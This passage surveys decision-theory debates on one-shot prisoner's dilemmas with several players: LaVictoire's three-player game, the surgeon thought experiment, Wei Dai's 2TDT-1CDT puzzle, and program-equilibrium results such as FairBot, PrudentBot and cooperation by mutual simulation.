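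Another commenter replied that refusing would not make such agents good competitors in general. They would be trying to get the most profitable partners for themselves, and eliminating DefectBots happens to help with that. Their ideal partners are two CooperateBots, because a TDT agent can defect against them and have 8 children. They might therefore keep CooperateBots in the population to exploit them, or even drive themselves to extinction by making CooperateBots too common.

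LaVictoire called this "a seriously sick idea" but doubted that agents could both set up such a population and exploit it. The payoffs support his doubt, at least in the long run. CooperateBots keep their share of the population only if they have as many children on average as TDT agents do, and no CooperateBot can have more than 6. TDT agents that preserve that share therefore can't average more than 6 either, and they would average 6 in a population of their own. At most, agents that play early could gain by slowing the CooperateBots' decline.

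### The surgeon and the traveller

LaVictoire wanted the puzzle to support a defence of consequentialism, the view that people should choose acts by their probable consequences. Critics often argue that in some dilemma a consequentialist would have to make a choice that leads to disaster, either in the long run or if everyone makes it, and that the theory therefore fails by its own standard. LaVictoire is suspicious of this argument because, if the critic can foresee the disaster, a consequentialist should be able to foresee it too and choose differently.

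He thinks such arguments rely on one of two hidden assumptions: that consequentialists care only about immediate consequences, or that they must follow CDT. His three-player game illustrates the first mistake. He illustrates the second with a case by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A surgeon has five patients who will die unless each receives a different organ. A healthy young traveller comes in for a check-up and matches all five. If the traveller disappeared, nobody would suspect the surgeon.

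If the killing might become known, a consequentialist has an ordinary reason not to do it, because people would start to avoid hospitals and become less healthy. Thomson's case removes that reason by making the killing secret, and LaVictoire accepts that a surgeon who follows CDT should then go ahead. He argues that TDT still forbids it. If TDT endorsed such secret killings, other people could work out that it did, and they would avoid any hospital run by surgeons who follow TDT, even if no one had yet been killed there. The surgeon should therefore consider what would happen if everyone at least as clever as the surgeon could deduce the surgeon's policy.

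LaVictoire draws a general principle from this, without proving it. He claims that a person's true valuation of all consequences, combined with a good decision theory, does at least as well as any deontology, meaning any set of fixed moral rules. He acknowledges that fixed rules are easier to follow and usually work about as well.

The commenter Alicorn objected that the case can be made harder by supposing that nobody will ever suspect the surgeon of following TDT. LaVictoire answered that the surgeon would then need to know vastly more than everyone else, since even a few people clever enough to suspect the truth could warn the rest. Another reader disagreed, arguing that people can imagine a surgeon reasoning this way without having any evidence that this one does, and that a warning most people can't understand won't keep them out of hospitals.

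The objection is strong because the surgeon's situation differs from the three-player game. In the game, Omega shows each player the others' source code, so a policy can't stay hidden. Patients have to guess at their surgeon's reasoning, and the worse they guess, the less the surgeon's policy affects whether they come. LaVictoire concedes in a footnote that TDT could endorse the killing if the surgeon's advantage were large enough, although he considers such an advantage implausible for a human. He adds that UDT would refuse even then, for the sake of other possible worlds in which people did suspect surgeons of having it.

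## Whether the agents decide alike: Wei Dai's puzzle and later proofs

LaVictoire's arithmetic assumes that all the TDT agents in a game make the same choice. Wei Dai had examined that assumption in August 2009, while Yudkowsky was still explaining TDT to LessWrong readers, by describing a game that he thought CDT clearly wins and TDT clearly loses.

### A game with an unknown partner

Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so neither cares how the other fares. You design a third AI, and Omega shows its source code to the first two. Omega then draws two of the three at random to play a one-shot PD, without telling either of them whom it is playing. These are the payoffs to each player:

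| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 6 | 1 |

If you submit a CDT agent, it will always defect. A TDT agent then has an even chance of playing your agent or the other TDT agent. If it cooperates, the other TDT agent does too, so it gets 5 against that agent and 0 against yours, an average of 2.5. If it defects, so does the other TDT agent, and it gets 1 against either opponent. Both TDT agents therefore cooperate, and your agent, whose opponent must be one of them, gets 6. If you submit a TDT agent instead, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. So even a designer who follows TDT should submit the CDT agent.

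Dai also imagined a version in which you have to play in person but can first rewrite your own decision procedure. Omega's AIs can't rewrite theirs, so they make no matching decision, and you would rewrite yours to defect. Dai concluded that TDT is not reflectively consistent, meaning that a TDT agent would not always choose to remain one.

Only two of the three agents in Dai's puzzle play, and the third is there to make the partner's identity uncertain. The TDT agents have read the CDT agent's code but don't know whether they are facing that agent. If Omega told them who their partner was, they would defect against the CDT agent and average 3, while the CDT agent would get only 1. LaVictoire's agents know who the other players are, but they can't help one without helping the other.

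Yudkowsky doubted that TDT agents would respond as Dai supposed. They might decide to defect whenever you submit a CDT agent, to give you a reason to submit a TDT agent. You would then get 1 with a CDT agent and 5 with a TDT agent. But if you submitted the CDT agent anyway, each of Omega's AIs would get 1.5 less on average by carrying out the threat. The outcome depends on which side can treat its own choice as settled and leave the other to adapt. Yudkowsky called this an open problem. Acting earlier doesn't settle it, because the agents reason about one another's choices before anyone acts.

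He also compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If the chance of facing the cardboard is low enough, TDT agents will keep cooperating and the cardboard will do better than them, but that doesn't make it more rational. He was wary of this argument because a card marked "only take box B" beats a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, and he counted that against CDT. He suggested that it matters who writes the card. A designer who submits a card marked "D" does so because of how the TDT agents will respond, so it is doubtful that the card's move really comes first.

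The share of TDT agents needed for cooperation depends on the payoffs. If TDT agents make up a share p of the possible partners, a TDT agent averages 5p by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting, so it cooperates when p is above one fifth. Dai argued that the threshold must be close to one if defectors can use their gains to reproduce or gather resources. A single defector could then start a chain reaction that leaves defectors holding everything the group owns.

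His payoffs support this if they represent numbers of children. In a large population with random pairing, cooperating TDT agents average 5p children and defectors average 5p + 1, where p is the TDT agents' share of the population. Defectors therefore have more children whatever the mix. If defectors start as 1% of the population, they make up about half of it after 22 generations. By the 26th, TDT agents are below one fifth and no longer gain by cooperating, so everyone defects and has one child instead of five. If the players could read each other's code, TDT agents would instead drive the defectors out.

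Foresight helps less here than in LaVictoire's game. His long-sighted agents could limit their refusals to games that included a DefectBot. The agents here can't recognise a defector, so to refuse one they have to refuse everybody.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

In Dai's second version, all three players run TDT and are identical except for their beliefs about how their choices are related. A and B believe their choices are perfectly correlated. All three believe C's choice is independent of A's and B's. C therefore defects, and A and B cooperate for the same reason as before. The outcome fits everyone's beliefs, so none of them has reason to think they were mistaken.

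The beliefs needn't be so extreme. With Dai's payoffs, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 5, so it gains on average if cooperating raises the chance that its partner cooperates by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose A and B think that cooperating raises each other's chance by 60 points, and everyone thinks the effect between C and either of them is 10 points. Averaged over an agent's two possible partners, the effect is 35 points for A and B, who cooperate, and 10 points for C, who defects.

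Dai wasn't sure where such beliefs would come from. The agents can't all have common knowledge of one another's code. But evolution or their programmers might have given them different mathematical intuitions. In that case, they would compute different things when they decide, and their beliefs about being uncorrelated would be true.

Yudkowsky asked why A and B wouldn't make their cooperation conditional on C's. Dai replied that they expect C not to respond, so they see nothing to gain. Yudkowsky thought this assumed that A and B had already agreed to cooperate without asking C for anything. He preferred to start with everyone defecting and getting 1. All three then have a reason to make their choices more dependent on one another, because universal cooperation would give them 5 each. This argument is persuasive if C expects the others to cooperate only if it does, but if C expects them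 to cooperate anyway, it can get 6 by defecting and only 5 by cooperating.

Dai saw two ways agents might become more correlated, but thought both were weak compared with being able to prove what one's source code is. Agents might converge on the same decision theory, but they could still differ in heuristics, prior beliefs and goals. Or they might deliberately make their moves conditional on each other's, but that is hard when neither side knows the other's code. Yudkowsky called these worries basically reasonable.

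They still disagreed about how correlated strangers' decisions are to begin with. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who say everyone will obviously defect are predicting that very different minds will reach the same answer, which he took as evidence of high correlation. Dai answered that if nobody smokes and nobody gets cancer, that doesn't show that smoking and cancer are correlated. He had a point, because to justify cooperating, an agent needs to know what its partner would do if the agent cooperated, and a record of universal defection contains no cases of cooperation.

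### Whether the defector's win counts against TDT

Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the puzzle in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*. He credits Dai with a version in which one CDT agent plays 99 agents that run a logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes TDT and UDT. For an even comparison, he has an LDT agent and a CDT agent play separate tournaments, each against 98 LDT agents. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the LDT agent scores 196 and the CDT agent 294.

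His first reply is that causal reasoning doesn't produce the advantage. A slightly different LDT agent whose choice wasn't correlated with those of the other 98 could also defect and score 294, and it would do better than CDT on problems like Newcomb's. This is right, but it doesn't help an ordinary LDT agent become uncorrelated. Yudkowsky had noted in 2009 that an agent can't leave a correlated group by deciding to, because the rest of the group would make the same decision for the same reason.

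In his second reply, Yudkowsky argues that the tournament is unfair because the LDT agent faces 98 players that mirror it and the CDT agent doesn't. He compares it to a case where a $20 bill lies in the street, and Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm would choose to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the money, while a CDT agent takes it and considers the test fair because Omega has already gone.

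The comparison is less convincing than the argument about correlation. Omega singles out one algorithm for punishment, but the 98 players in the tournament don't know who is visiting and treat every visitor alike. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, granting that the tournament seems natural or realistic in some sense, and that such cases technically refute the general claim that LDT agents end up rich on a strictly wider class of fair problems than CDT agents.

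A commenter on his page, Jaime Sevilla Molina, didn't see how LDT was losing. The LDT agent would score only 98 if it and its 98 counterparts defected, so it is right to cooperate unless its goal is to outscore the CDT agent. LaVictoire's readers had defended TDT in the same way.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) still lists the puzzle among seven unsolved problems, under the name "2TDT-1CDT", and describes most of them as "wide open". He is troubled that a CDT agent in this position seems to have good reason not to become more like a UDT agent, which makes it hard to call UDT a clear advance.

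One commenter thought the puzzle was no great problem for TDT or UDT, because it is always profitable if others believe their choices are correlated with yours and you know they aren't, just as it is profitable to be able to cheat when everyone believes you can't. Another commenter proposed agents that begin with ambitious demands and lower them until some group can guarantee what its members demand. Three identical such agents would all cooperate, but if one lowered its demands much more slowly than the others, it might defect while they cooperated. A CDT agent could then adopt the new theory and lose nothing. Dai found this plausible if the mathematics works out, but noted that it leaves open how an agent should choose its starting beliefs.

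### Cooperation by proof

In LaVictoire's game the players can read one another's code, so they don't have to guess whether their decisions are correlated. In the 2011 thread, Vladimir Nesov still doubted that TDT was specified well enough to guarantee cooperation. Two TDT agents in exactly the same position will cooperate, but Nesov pointed out that this is superrationality and doesn't depend on anything specific to TDT. If their positions differ, one might hold out for more.

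In the project partners' dilemma, with payoffs of 70, 50, 30 and 10, suppose Y always cooperates and X defects 40% of the time. X averages 58 and Y 34, so both do better than the 30 they would get from mutual defection. Nothing in TDT rules out this bargain in favour of mutual cooperation, which would give each of them 50. Nesov accepted that LaVictoire's game avoids the difficulty as long as its TDT agents are suitably identical, because any two of them could swap places without changing the game. Another commenter thought this symmetry was unnecessary, since agents that can read each other's code can check whether their cooperation will be returned.

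It is hard to check whether agents decide alike. Dai had earlier imagined two TDT-like agents, one with enough computing power to simulate the other completely. Once the stronger agent knows the other's move, any correlation between their choices no longer affects its decision, so it defects. The weaker agent expects this and defects too.

In 2012 LaVictoire tried to write TDT as an explicit algorithm for two players. In his first attempt, an agent works out how its opponent would treat CooperateBot and DefectBot, and imitates whichever would score higher. Two such agents defect against each other, because each would exploit a CooperateBot. He then let the agent also consider conditional strategies, such as cooperating exactly when it predicts that its opponent will cooperate. The new agent picks the strategy that would score highest and, before playing it, checks that the opponent would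 treat the agent itself equally well. Two of these agents cooperate with each other.

LaVictoire later warned that his argument for this result was flawed as written, though he had found a fix. The existence of a suitable proof doesn't guarantee that an agent's check will find it. He also noted that two of his agents with different favourite deals would reach no deal, even if both would have accepted a compromise, so Nesov's bargaining problem remained.

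In 2014, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a program called FairBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

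A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other player cooperates, so it isn't obvious what two FairBots do. Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem to show that they cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate itself, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, which gives each FairBot the proof it needs.

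The argument still works if the two programs are written in different programming languages and, within limits, even if they use different formal systems. LaVictoire and colleagues contrast this with CliqueBot, which two people invented independently in the 1980s and wrote in different languages, so their versions would have defected against each other.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which gains it nothing. The paper therefore introduces PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot, as a TDT agent should. LaVictoire and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because their setting assumes that agents can exchange code with perfect reliability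 and carry out computations that may be intractable.

Löb's theorem also works with three players, but proof alone doesn't prevent free riding. Suppose a program in LaVictoire's game cooperates if it can prove that at least one other player will. Two such programs cooperate even when the third player is a DefectBot, which then has 8 children. If the program instead requires a proof that both others will cooperate, three copies still cooperate, but a DefectBot gets nothing from them. So proof can replace the assumption that agents decide alike, but the agents' goals still have to determine what they try to prove.

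Later work has addressed the assumptions of unlimited computing power and perfect access to code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and verify their own results with the proof checker Lean. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

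They also let a program receive a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief can range from certainty about the exact program to no information. In their two-player PD experiments, more information increased both the amount of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs multiplied. Both puzzles fall within this range. LaVictoire's agents have full information about the other players, while Dai's know which programs are in the pool but not which one they have met.

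### Three or more programs

Game theorists judge such programs by a different standard from TDT's. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium, for any number of players, as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Like CDT, this test holds the other programs fixed, so cooperation must come from what the programs read rather than from any correlation between the people who submit them.

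LaVictoire's TDT agents fail the test because, when three of them play, a player who switched to DefectBot would have 8 children instead of 6. If the three programs instead cooperate only when both others cooperate, they pass, since a player who switched to DefectBot would have only 2.

Tennenholtz's theorem guarantees that such equilibria exist for any number of players, but it relies on programs that compare code, as CliqueBot does. Programs can avoid that weakness by using proofs instead, but proofs may be impossible to find if the other program is something like a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask what programs can achieve by running one another.

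With two players, a simple method works. A program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The opponent may simulate the program in turn, but eventually one of the simulations cooperates outright and the chain ends.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which may start two more simulations. Every simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. If ε is 0.1, the average is 1.8, and the tenth level contains an average of about 357 simulations. The process then has a one in nine chance of finishing. Raising ε to one half would ensure that it finishes, but the programs would then cooperate unconditionally half the time, and others could exploit them.

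A program could instead simulate just one of the other players, chosen at random. This is enough for LaVictoire's game. If ε is 0.1 and one of the three players switches to DefectBot, that player averages about 3.1 children instead of 6.

Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which it isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can leave the payoffs alone or transfer 3 from one of the other two players to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 transfers nothing, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 after player 1 transfers 3 to player 3. That is still more than 6, so the transfer deters player 2 only if player 3 defects as well, which leaves player 2 with 5.

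Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may be the offender, or it may be helping to punish player 3 for defecting in a simulation that player 2 ran. Player 1 can't tell which, and if it fines player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11. LaVictoire's game doesn't have this problem, because a player can only punish by defecting, which hurts both of the others equally.

Shared randomness solves both problems. Cooper and colleagues let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game each program simulates. To simulate those rounds, a program runs all the players on the same sequence with some of its first entries removed. Each simulated program has fewer earlier rounds to simulate than the program that started it, so the process ends. Player 1 now sees the whole history, including who defected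 first. The programs can sustain any outcome the players can jointly reach that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

Without a shared random sequence, simulation can't achieve all of these outcomes in every game, and which ones it can achieve is still unknown. It can still achieve them all when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. LaVictoire's game has that form, so programs that simulate one another can sustain cooperation among all three players even without shared randomness.
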